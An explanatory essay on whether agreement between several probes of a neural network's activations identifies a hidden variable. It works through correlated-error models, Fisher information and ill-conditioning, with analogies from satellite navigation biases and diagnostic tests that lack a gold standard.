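# Can correlated probe readouts identify a hidden variable in a neural network?

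## Hidden variables, probes and what it means to identify something

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Researchers can record every number in those calculations, but they often want to know something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a language model treats a sentence as true. Such a quantity is called a hidden variable. To estimate it, researchers fit small models called probes to the recorded numbers, and they often fit several. When the probes agree, they may all be picking up the hidden variable, or they may all be picking up something else, such as the length of the sentence or how confident its wording sounds.

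The problem is much older than neural networks. Doctors infer an infection from tests that all make mistakes, and neuroscientists infer what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The errors in their measurements can also be correlated, and the same mathematics determines when agreement between measurements is enough to identify the hidden variable.

### Activations and probes

A network computes in stages called layers. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers computed there for a given input. At each layer, a language model produces one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and in a large model each list has thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat assistants, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey). Many probes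 take their input from the residual stream.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one, runs them through the network without changing it, and saves the activations. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

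score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training adjusts w and b until past-tense sentences get high scores and the others low ones, with as little error as possible. The score for one input is the probe's readout, and the same word serves for the number that any other instrument gives, such as a blood test.

The researcher then tests the probe on labelled sentences it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of these sentences whose scores fall on the correct side of a chosen cut-off. AUROC, the other common measure, does not need a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

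A difference-of-means probe requires no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive examples. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new input's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers train one to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then name a direction by looking at which inputs activate it.

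Steering changes activations instead of reading them. While the network runs, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activation at one layer and observes how the output changes. For example, steering along a "refusal" direction can strongly change whether a model declines requests. Barez and colleagues accept this as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of how refusal works.

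### Inverse problems

Probing means working backwards. The hidden variables help to produce the activations, and through them the readouts; the researcher holds the readouts and wants the hidden variables. Statisticians call a task of this shape an inverse problem:

readouts = forward map(hidden variables) + noise

The forward map is the rule by which hidden variables produce readouts, before noise is added. For a bathroom scale, it converts a person's weight into a needle position, and the manufacturer knows it. For a language model's representation of whether a statement is true, the forward map is not known in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from labelled examples or assume something about its form.

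Delatte (2025), in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics*, argues that this problem is general and not limited to hard cases. A statistical model that contains only observable quantities can describe data, and data can test every part of it. A model that includes an unobservable quantity can also explain the data, but some of its assumptions about that quantity can't be tested. Delatte calls adding such a quantity a "leap of faith". Data can still provide a partial check, because assumptions about hidden quantities often have observable consequences that data can refute. Researchers take a step of this kind whenever they name a readout "truth" or "deception".

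A hidden quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited readouts would leave only one possible value for it. A cook who weighs a jar empty and then full can identify the weight of the jam. If the cook weighs only the full jar, a heavy jar with little jam can give the same reading as a light jar with a lot of jam. These two possibilities are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same distribution of readouts, so no number of repeat weighings can distinguish them.

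Jin and Rinard (2024) give an example in *Latent Causal Probing*, where they trained a small language model on text about a robot that moves around a grid. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and the list of commands in between. The hidden variables were the intermediate grids, which the text never included. Suppose a program begins with "put marker" and then "turn right". On the ordinary account, the robot puts down a marker and then turns. On a rival account, "put marker" makes the robot jump to a random square, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down the marker and turns it. Both accounts lead to the same final grid, but they differ in the grid after the first command. If the training data contained only that program, it could not distinguish the two accounts. A program that ended in "put marker" could, because the grid after the last command is visible.

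Assumptions, like extra data, can narrow the possible values of an unknown quantity. Suppose a hidden quantity has a linear relationship with an outcome, and a researcher measures both with independent noise. If the hidden quantity and the noise are all normally distributed, even unlimited data can only narrow the slope of the line to a range. If the hidden quantity is not normally distributed, the slope is identifiable, even with the same instruments and the same amount of noise.

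Sparse autoencoders face this difficulty too. According to Barez and colleagues, training can recover the true dictionary of directions, if there is one, when the directions are close enough to perpendicular, but in large language models they probably overlap too much. Retraining from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of the directions. We would expect this if many dictionaries fit about equally well, although imperfect training could also account for some of it.

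A quantity can be identifiable in principle but hard to estimate accurately. Someone who sights a distant ship from two windows of the same house has enough information to work out how far away it is, but the two lines of sight are almost parallel, so a tiny error in either angle shifts the answer by miles. Two probes that respond to nearly the same mixture of variables create much the same problem, because small errors in the readouts become large errors in the answer. Such a problem is called ill-conditioned, and conditioning is the general term for how sensitive the answer is to these errors.

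The last term is conditional independence. Two thermometers in a room rise and fall together over the day because the temperature does. If the temperature is held fixed, the readings vary only through each instrument's own error. If those errors are unrelated, the readings are conditionally independent given the temperature. They are not conditionally independent if both thermometers hang in the same sunny window, because both read high when the sun reaches them. Averaging the two readings does not remove this shared error. Conditional independence is a demanding assumption for probes. Researchers usually train them on activations from one network, and often on the same labelled sentences, so their errors can coincide in many ways.

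### Three questions about any set of readouts

It is easy to run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Uniqueness: do the readouts, together with the assumptions, fix some variable uniquely?
- Estimation: can anyone estimate that variable with realistic noise and a realistic amount of data?
- Naming: is it the variable whose name the probe carries?

The ship example satisfies uniqueness but not estimation. The thermometers in the sunny window are more misleading. They may determine a unique temperature and measure it very precisely, but that temperature is the window's. Someone who wanted the room's temperature would get the wrong number, even though the two instruments agree closely. Adding a thermometer on the opposite wall would help, but adding more in the same window would not.

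### Why probe accuracy answers none of them

Accuracy measures how often a probe's output matches the labels on a test set. It comes closest to answering the estimation question, and partly answers it for a property like tense, because a grammarian can check the labels. But when the variable is what a model takes to be true, the labels record what is true, which differs wherever the model is mistaken. If a probe disagrees with five labels in a hundred, it may have misread the model five times or correctly read five of the model's mistakes, and accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

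Much of the research on probing has found other things that accuracy can't distinguish. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed ResNet-50, a trained image classifier. The probes' error in naming the object fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since the network computes each from what came before. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were still random. The error still dropped from 8% to 2% across its layers, so a low error need not reflect anything that the network has learned.

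Over the next few years, researchers used probes to decode many linguistic properties from language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of this success was due to the probes themselves. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

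| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the more flexible one could have come close to that score by memorising words. The choice of measure also changed which layer of ELMo looked better. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), while the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

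*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The objection seems right, and it limits what low selectivity means, because a probe that can memorise has not necessarily done so on the real task.

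A property can be easy to decode from a network even if it didn't help with the task the network was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, where it did vary. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network had trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the score for this type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%.

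In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt argues that information a network makes easy to extract is worth knowing about even if the network's own output does not depend on it, because other people may build on the same activations. Hewitt also proposes a stricter measure, in which the researcher trains one probe on a simple baseline, such as the identity of the word, and another on the baseline together with the activations, and counts only the improvement. The argument is a fair defence of probing as a way to study what activations contain. It does not help someone who wants to know what a particular model represents as true, because that person needs to know whether the variable the probe reads has been named correctly.

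The most direct way to address uniqueness is to train a separate probe for the rival account. Jin and Rinard did this with the robot. They trained some probes to predict the intermediate grids under the ordinary meaning of the commands and others to predict the grids under altered meanings, then counted only the margin by which the first set outperformed the second. They take the positive margin as evidence that the model represents the intermediate grids. The method works there because the researchers wrote the rules that generated the text and could write others. Jin and Rinard concede that it is hard to apply to a property like part of speech, where one would have to specify what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

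Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around a particular confound, a variable that correlates with the hidden one and that a probe may detect instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a successful answer when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position cannot fully explain their performance. The probes could still be detecting some other variable that differs between successful and failed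 states at the same position, and ruling that out would require a control designed for that variable.

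## Two correlated readings worked through in numbers

Suppose two probes run on the same inputs and their readouts have a correlation of 0.98. A researcher cannot tell from this correlation alone whether the readouts identify the hidden variable, because the correlation may come from that variable, from an error that both probes share, or from a disturbance that one readout captures well enough for the researcher to subtract it from the other.

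### Three models with the same correlation

Let s be the hidden variable and x1 and x2 the two readouts. All the components below have mean zero and are independent of one another. In the signal model, each readout is s plus a little noise of its own:

x1 = s + e1

x2 = s + e2

The variance of s is 0.98 and the variance of each noise term is 0.02, so each readout has variance 1. The readouts share only s, so their correlation is 0.98. Averaging them leaves s unchanged and halves the noise variance to 0.01. The average therefore correlates with s at √(0.98/0.99), or about 0.995.

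The shared-error model adds a component c that enters both readouts, like the sun on the two thermometers in the same window:

x1 = s + c + e1

x2 = s + c + e2

Now s has variance 0.10, c has 0.88 and each noise term still has 0.02. Each readout again has variance 1, and their correlation is again 0.10 + 0.88 = 0.98. But the average of the two readouts correlates with s at only √(0.10/0.99), or about 0.32.

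These two models have the same covariance matrix. If all the components are normally distributed, the covariance matrix and the means fix the whole distribution of the readouts, so the models are observationally equivalent. Any other division of 0.98 between s and c fits as well as 0.10 and 0.88, and the correlation between the average and s can be anything from 0 to 0.995. Stein (2015), in *Identifiability and Underdetermined Inverse Problems*, applies the term identifiable to functions of the unknowns, such as a sum, as well as to the unknowns themselves. Here the total of 0.98 is identifiable, but the signal's share of it is not. The data only confine that share to a range, called the identified set, which runs from 0 to 0.98.

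In the reference model, the second readout contains no signal at all:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The disturbance d makes up 96.04% of the variance of x1, and s makes up the rest. The correlation between the two readings is √0.9604, which is again 0.98. Their average correlates with s at only 0.10, which is worse than x1 alone, but subtracting the second reading from x1 gives s exactly.

| Model | Correlation of x1 with s | Correlation of the average with s | Correlation of x1 − x2 with s |
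|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Shared error | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

The variance of x2 is 0.9604 in the reference model and 1 in the other two, but this difference doesn't identify the model, because the scale of a probe's readout is arbitrary. If a researcher divides each readout by its standard deviation, as is common, the covariance matrix becomes identical to the other two, and the formula for recovering s becomes x1 − 0.98 x2. Someone who has only the two readouts has no basis for deciding whether to add or subtract them.

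An experiment that holds s fixed would distinguish the models. In the signal model, the remaining variation is small and uncorrelated. In the shared-error model, each readout keeps a variance of 0.90, and the correlation between them is about 0.98. In the reference model, the readouts are perfectly correlated. The experiment requires setting s, or at least recognising inputs that have the same value of s. This is easy for a property like tense, but doing it for what a language model represents as true would require solving most of the original problem.

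### Fisher information

In these models it was obvious which combination of readouts to use. Fisher information gives the answer in general, provided that someone knows how each readout responds to the hidden variable and how the noise behaves. Write the readouts as

x = a s + noise

where a lists the sensitivities, meaning how far each readout moves when s rises by one unit, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Take any weighted sum of the readouts, w'x (the dash means that the weights multiply the readouts one by one and the products are then added). On average this sum equals (w'a)s, so it is an unbiased estimate of s when w'a = 1. Its error variance is w'Σw. Minimising that variance while keeping w'a = 1 gives

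w = Σ⁻¹a / (a'Σ⁻¹a)

error variance = 1 / (a'Σ⁻¹a)

The quantity a'Σ⁻¹a is the Fisher information, which is defined as the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. The slope measures how sharply the probability of the observed readouts changes with s. For normal noise, the slope is a'Σ⁻¹(x − as), and its variance is a'Σ⁻¹a. *The sign rule and beyond* (2013), a paper on how groups of neurons encode a stimulus, uses the same formula, and its inverse is the smallest error variance that a linear unbiased estimate can reach.

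For two readouts with unit noise variance and noise correlation r, the formula becomes

information = (a1² − 2r a1a2 + a2²) / (1 − r²)

| Sensitivities | Information, independent noise | Information, noise correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 1.005 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.81 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 13.1 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 50.3 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 200 |

One readout alone has an information of 1. If both readouts respond equally to s, correlated noise means the second adds almost no information. If only the first responds, the same noise correlation makes the pair fifty times as informative as the first alone. The best estimate is then x1 − 0.99 x2, with an error variance of about 0.02. The second readout is a suppressor, a measurement that carries no signal but improves the estimate by cancelling noise. Trained decoders often give suppressors large weights.

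A weighting can remove the noise without removing the signal only if the noise moves the readouts in different proportions than the signal does. Neuroscientists have long studied this problem in neurons. They distinguish noise correlations, which remain when the same stimulus is repeated, from signal correlations, which arise because neurons respond to similar features. *The Sign Rule and Beyond* reports that earlier studies found noise correlations can improve the encoding of a stimulus, worsen it or make little difference, depending on how the two kinds of correlation align.

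The gain from subtraction depends on knowing the noise correlation accurately. Particle physicists face this problem when they combine measurements of one quantity, such as the mass of the top quark. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, work through an example with two measurements, 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, whose errors have a correlation of 0.875. The best weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the combined value is 98.0 ± 3.16. This value is correctly below both measurements because the two errors tend to have the same sign, and the less precise measurement tends to have the larger error. Since the less precise measurement came out higher, both are probably too high.

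Valassi and Chierici show that the calculated error is largest when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller measurement error to the larger, which is 0.5 here. There, the second measurement adds nothing to the estimate. Beyond that value, more correlation makes the calculated error smaller, until it reaches zero at a correlation of 1. They warn that assuming full correlation is not cautious in this range, though physicists often treat systematic errors this way because they think it is. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) repeats the warning. If the true correlation in the example were 0.5 and someone kept the weights 1.5 and −0.5, the real error would be 5.3, not 3.16, and the first measurement alone would have a smaller error.

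Probes also make the formula harder to apply, because it requires the correlation between the readouts' errors, while the researcher sees the correlation between the readouts themselves, which mixes error with signal. The readouts correlate at exactly 0.98 in both the signal model and the shared-error model, but their errors correlate at 0 in the signal model and at about 0.98 in the shared-error model.

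### What averaging can and cannot do

When a researcher has many readouts and no reason to prefer one over another, the natural step is to average them. Suppose that each of n readouts equals s plus an error of variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size rσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

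σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors this is the familiar σ²/n. With any positive r it levels off at rσ², however many readouts there are. Another way to express the same thing is to ask how many independent readouts would give an equally precise average. This effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and it can never exceed 1/r. With an error correlation of 0.1, ten readouts are worth about 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 9.2, with a ceiling of 10. With a correlation of 0.9, a hundred readouts are worth 1.1. In the shared-error model, going from two readouts to infinitely many would raise the average's correlation with s from 0.318 to 0.319. The same limit applies to an ensemble of probes that share most of their errors.

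Even weak correlations matter when n is large, as *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* points out in a review of the theory for neurons. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* gives the harmful kind a precise form. The noise covariance has an ordinary part, with variance V for each neuron, and a part proportional to aa', which moves the neurons in exactly the direction that a change in the stimulus would. If I₀ is the information without the second part and ε is its strength, the Fisher information is

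I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

Adding neurons can raise I₀ without limit, but the information never exceeds 1/ε. This limit is easy to explain when the sensitivities are constant, because this kind of noise is then equivalent to a random shift in s, and every neuron responds to the shifted value.

Such noise does not always do harm. Fisher information measures how well neighbouring values of a stimulus can be told apart. If the sensitivities change from one value to another, noise that blurs neighbouring values can still reduce the overlap between the responses to distant ones. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) finds that sufficiently strong noise of this kind can increase mutual information, which takes the whole range of stimuli into account, unless the neurons respond to the stimulus in exactly the same way. Near-identical readouts therefore do not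 benefit.

Recordings from mice suggest that the ceiling is real. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* describes simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the primary visual cortex while the animals watched a moving stimulus. In these recordings, information about the direction of movement grew more slowly than the number of neurons because of correlated noise. The paper predicts that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, would hold 95% of the information. This prediction is an extrapolation to populations many times larger than those recorded.

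### Two unknowns and nearly the same equation twice

So far there has been one hidden variable and some noise. A different difficulty appears when two hidden variables, u and v, contribute to both readouts in almost the same proportions:

y1 = u + v

y2 = u + 1.01v

Without noise, the solution is unique. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v = 100(y2 − y1), and u follows. If u is 3 and v is 2, the readouts are 5 and 5.02. If an error of 0.01, about one part in five hundred, raises the second readout to 5.03, the solution becomes u = 2 and v = 3. The error swaps the two values but leaves their sum at 5.

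The condition number measures this sensitivity. How much the readouts move for a given change in u and v depends on the direction of the change. Raising u and v together moves the readouts by about 2.005 times the size of the change, while raising u and lowering v by almost the same amount moves them by only about 0.005 times. These are the largest and smallest possible factors, and the condition number is their ratio, about 400. If each readout has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the sum u + v has an error of σ, while u and v separately have errors of about 142σ and 141σ.

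Bringing the error in v down to σ would take 20,000 repeat measurements with independent errors, and if the errors are shared, even unlimited repeats may not be enough. Replacing the second instrument with one that responds to u + 2v would help far more, because it would cut the condition number to about 7.

Regression has its own name for the effect, variance inflation. Suppose a researcher tries to predict a model's behaviour from the readouts of two probes and wants to know how much each contributes. If the readouts have correlation r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is larger than it would be with uncorrelated readouts by the factor

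1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.98 the factor is about 25, so the standard errors are about five times as large. They grow because only the part of one readout that the other cannot predict helps to separate their contributions, and that part is 1 − r², or 4%, of its variance. The regression may still predict well on new inputs of the same kind, since a change in one coefficient can be largely offset by a change in the other, but its estimates of how much each probe contributes are unreliable. Dropping one probe produces a small standard error for the other, but only because the researcher has assumed that the dropped probe contributes nothing.

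The same factor explains why u and v are hard to estimate separately. If v were known, the two readouts would give u with an error variance of σ²/2. With v unknown, the error variance is 20,201σ², which is 40,402 times as large. This ratio equals 1/(1 − r²), where r measures how nearly parallel the effects of u and v on the readouts are. *Clustering reveals limits of parameter identifiability in multi-parameter models of biochemical dynamics* uses this idea to test models with many unknowns. A parameter passes only if the correlation between its effects on the data and the closest match that the other parameters can jointly produce is below a chosen threshold.

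### What regularisation adds

The usual remedy for an ill-conditioned problem is regularisation. Instead of looking only for the values that fit the readouts best, the researcher adds a penalty for values that seem implausible, such as very large ones. For u and v, one could minimise

(squared misfit to y1 and y2) + β(u² + v²)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.01. For the readouts 5 and 5.02, which come from u = 3 and v = 2, the solution is about 2.5 for each. For the readouts 5 and 5.01, which come from u = 4 and v = 1, it is also about 2.5 for each. The answer is now stable, and small errors in the readouts hardly change it. But the readouts supplied only the total. The even split came from the penalty, because for a given total the sum of squares is smallest when the two values are equal.

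In *Estimating and Using Information in Inverse Problems*, Bangerth, Johnson and colleagues build their measure of the information about each unknown from a sum with one term for every measurement and another for the penalty. The penalty term remains even when there are no measurements, so a large penalty weight β yields a large value for the information. They acknowledge in a footnote that this does not make the solution accurate if the confidence in the penalty was misplaced. They also note that many studies choose β by trial and error until the results look reasonable, which means the researcher's expectations can easily influence the results.

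Another limitation of their measure is that, to save computation, it is calculated for each unknown as if the others were fixed. For u in the example above, without a penalty, that implies an error of 0.7σ, when the real error is 142σ. Bangerth and colleagues call the definition a pragmatic compromise. It seems reasonable for their main application, deciding where to use a finer grid, but it would be a poor guide to whether two nearly interchangeable variables can be told apart.

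Regularisation can still be justified when there is reason to believe its assumption. Seismologists who map the Earth's interior, for example, have few measurements from beneath the oceans, but they have physical reasons to expect some smoothness there. Where there is no such reason, Stein suggests estimating what the data do identify and reporting the whole set of solutions compatible with that estimate. For readouts of 5 and 5.02 with an error of about 0.01, that would mean reporting a total close to 5 and a wide range of possible splits.

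### Two ranges to one satellite

Satellite navigation contains most of these problems in a single instrument. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal. On the way down, the signal crosses the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons, and the electrons delay it, so the measured range comes out too long. About 99.9% of the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's frequency, as Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Combination of GNSS Measurements*, explain. A receiver that measures the range on two frequencies can exploit this. For the GPS frequencies L1 and L2, the frequency ratio is 77/60, so the delay on L2 is γ = (77/60)² ≈ 1.65 times the delay on L1. Apart from noise,

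P1 = D + I

P2 = D + γI

where P1 and P2 are the two measured ranges, I is the delay on L1 expressed as a distance, and D contains everything that is the same on both frequencies, including the true distance and the clock errors.

The two ranges are over 20,000 kilometres and typically differ by metres. As the satellite crosses the sky they rise and fall together almost perfectly, and their average is useless for studying the ionosphere. The difference removes D, as subtraction removed the disturbance in the reference model:

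I = (P2 − P1) / (γ − 1)

Combining the two ranges amplifies their noise. If the ranges have independent noise with standard deviation σ, their difference has noise of √2σ, and dividing by 0.65 raises that to about 2.2σ. The range corrected for the ionosphere, (γP1 − P2)/(γ − 1), has noise of about 3σ. In a companion article, *GNSS Measurement features and noise*, the same three researchers compared formulas of this kind with data from a receiver in Barcelona and found good agreement. The condition number is about 9, compared with 400 for u and v, so the estimation problem is manageable.

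The more serious difficulty is that the electronics in the satellite and in the receiver also delay the two signals by slightly different amounts. The difference is really

P2 − P1 = (γ − 1)I + b

where b is the combined instrument bias. As with the jam and the jar, the reading fixes only the total. Longer averaging reduces the noise but leaves b where it was. A bias of one nanosecond shifts the difference by 30 centimetres and the estimated L1 delay by about 46. In *Combining pairs of signals and clock definition*, another article in the series, Sanz Subirana and colleagues write the equations so that the delay and the bias always appear as a sum. This has a convenient consequence for navigation. The combination that removes the ionosphere removes the bias along with it, so someone who only wants a position never needs to separate them. Someone who wants to measure the ionosphere does.

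The satellite's motion can be used to separate the delay from the bias. A signal takes a longer path through the ionosphere when the satellite is near the horizon than when it is overhead, so the delay changes as the satellite moves, while the bias stays the same. Suppose the reading is 13 units when the satellite is overhead and 23 when it is lower, at a position where the delay is assumed to be twice as large. If the ionosphere is otherwise the same in both places, the overhead delay is 10 and the bias is 3. But the factor of two comes from a model of how electrons are distributed with height. If the right factor is 1.8, the overhead delay is 12.5 and the bias is 0.5, and these values fit both readings just as well.

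Coster, Rideout and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical framework for estimating GNSS bias*, do this with large numbers of measurements. They scale each measurement to its vertical equivalent and take differences between pairs, assuming that the ionosphere is similar at nearby places and times. They quantify this assumption by letting the expected discrepancy grow by half a unit of electron content for every 100 kilometres between two measurements and by 20 units for every hour, and they give less weight to pairs that are further apart. The biases then become the unknowns in a linear inverse problem with more equations than unknowns, and the equations are well behaved as much because of the assumptions as because of the data.

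Even a network of receivers cannot fully separate satellite biases from receiver biases. The two affect a reading only through their sum, so adding a constant to every satellite's bias and subtracting it from every receiver's leaves the readings unchanged. By convention, analysts require the satellite biases to sum to zero. The satellite estimates may therefore all be off by the same constant, with the opposite error in the receiver biases.

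*Sensitivity of Receiver Differential Code Bias Estimates to Mapping Functions* (2025) measured how much the assumed shape of the ionosphere affects estimates of receiver bias. In a simulated ionosphere where the true biases were known, the average error was below 0.1 nanoseconds with some assumed shapes and over 1.5 with others, including one that represents all the electrons as a thin shell at a height of 550 kilometres. The paper then applied eight assumed shapes to the same real measurements from 2020 to mid-2024, changing nothing else. The resulting biases mostly differed by no more than one nanosecond in the first two years, but regularly differed by two or three in 2023 and 2024, when the ionosphere was more active. Three nanoseconds correspond to about 1.4 metres of L1 delay.

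Several analysis centres publish their own estimates of these biases, and most of them agree to within a fraction of a nanosecond. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because some of the centres assume the same shape for the ionosphere or an approximation to it. The published values largely follow those that the 2025 paper obtained with the 550-kilometre shell. They also rise and fall with the electron content above the receiver, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, although there is little physical reason for the ionosphere to affect a receiver's electronics. Most likely, the estimated bias includes part of the ionosphere's delay. With a shell at 350 kilometres the correlation was negative, and at about 450 it disappeared. Checking for this correlation is a partial check of the kind that Delatte describes, but it does not identify the right shape, because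 the lack of correlation favours 450 kilometres while the simulation gave the most accurate biases at 350.

Using more receivers brings the estimates closer to published values but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Elghazouly, Doma and Sedeek found in *Estimating satellite and receiver differential code bias* that their estimates from a network differed from published values by at most 0.15 nanoseconds, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 for two methods that used a single station. However, their model places the ionosphere in a thin shell at the height used by one of the centres that produce such values, so an error from that choice could affect both sets of values and would not show up in the comparison. Measuring the receiver's delay directly would avoid assumptions about the ionosphere, although calibrating the receiver alone leaves out the delay in the antenna cable.

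## Medical tests when no test is known to be right

Researchers can check a new medical test by trying it on people whose true condition a gold standard has already established, just as engineers can calibrate a navigation receiver directly when they can feed it signals with a known delay. A gold standard is a reference test that makes no errors, and many diseases don't have one. Walter and Irwig reported in a 1988 review that about a third of medical articles on diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

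Researchers still want to know the prevalence, which is the share of people who are ill, and how far to trust each test. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If researchers treat an older test as perfect when evaluating a new one, the older test's errors count against the new test. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that if the older test gives some false positives, a new test that correctly clears those people will seem to have missed cases, and its estimated sensitivity will be too low.

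### Counting frequencies and unknowns

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, discuss 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada whom doctors tested for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Each person had a stool examination for the parasite under a microscope and a blood test for antibodies (serology).

| | Stool positive | Stool negative |
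|---|---|---|
| Serology positive | 38 | 87 |
| Serology negative | 2 | 35 |

The table's four cells must add up to 162, so only three of them are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the stool examination is perfect, the prevalence is 25% and serology has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 29%. If serology is perfect, the prevalence is 77% and the stool examination has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. Both accounts fit the table exactly, so they are observationally equivalent. Dendukuri and Joseph also list a prevalence of 100%, but this fits the whole table only if the tests' errors are correlated. With independent errors, about 31 people would have tested positive on both tests, but 38 did.

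Hui and Walter showed that a second population can make up the shortfall. Two populations give six free frequencies. If each test is equally accurate in both, the second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, for a total of six unknowns.

The method works because each population's table is a mixture of two tables that nobody can see, one for ill people and one for healthy people. The prevalence sets the proportions of the mixture. Two different mixtures fix a straight line on which the two unseen tables must also lie. If the tests are conditionally independent, their results are unrelated within each unseen table, and in general only two points on the line have that property. This argument needs three assumptions:

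- The tests' errors are independent, both among the ill and among the healthy.
- The prevalences differ. If they are equal, the two mixtures coincide and do not fix a line.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. Otherwise the populations are not mixtures of the same two tables, and each new population adds three frequencies and five unknowns.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They had results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and found that each test missed just over 3% of cases.

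Another set of figures fits the data equally well, because the calculation finds the two unseen tables but not which one belongs to the ill. Swapping the tables changes the prevalences to 97.3% and 28.3% and makes both tests wrong at least 96% of the time. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* calls such pairs mirror images and notes that outside knowledge usually makes the choice easy. Hui and Walter assume that the standard test is better than chance.

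The six unknowns use up all six frequencies, so none is left to test the assumptions. Hui and Walter did have outside evidence from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test missed 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The agreement is reassuring, especially because both are skin tests, whereas Hui and Walter recommend assuming independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But these patients all had tuberculosis, so they can't be used to check the estimates of false positives.

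A third test can take the place of a second population. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* restates Hui and Walter's condition that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, which is two populations for two tests and one for three. Three tests have eight possible patterns of results, so there are seven free frequencies, the same as the number of unknowns.

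In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Janes and Pepe derive formulas for this case from the associations between the tests. Let p be the prevalence and let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is zero for a test no better than chance. With independent errors, the covariance between tests 1 and 2 is

c12 = p(1 − p) J1 J2

and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Let t be the three-way association, the average product of the three results' deviations from their means. It equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J1 J2 J3. The accuracies cancel in the ratio

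t² / (c12 c13 c23) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

so the ratio depends only on the prevalence. A value of 2.25, for example, means a prevalence of 20% or, in the mirror image, 80%. Once p is known, the covariances give each J, and each test's overall positive rate then gives its sensitivity and specificity.

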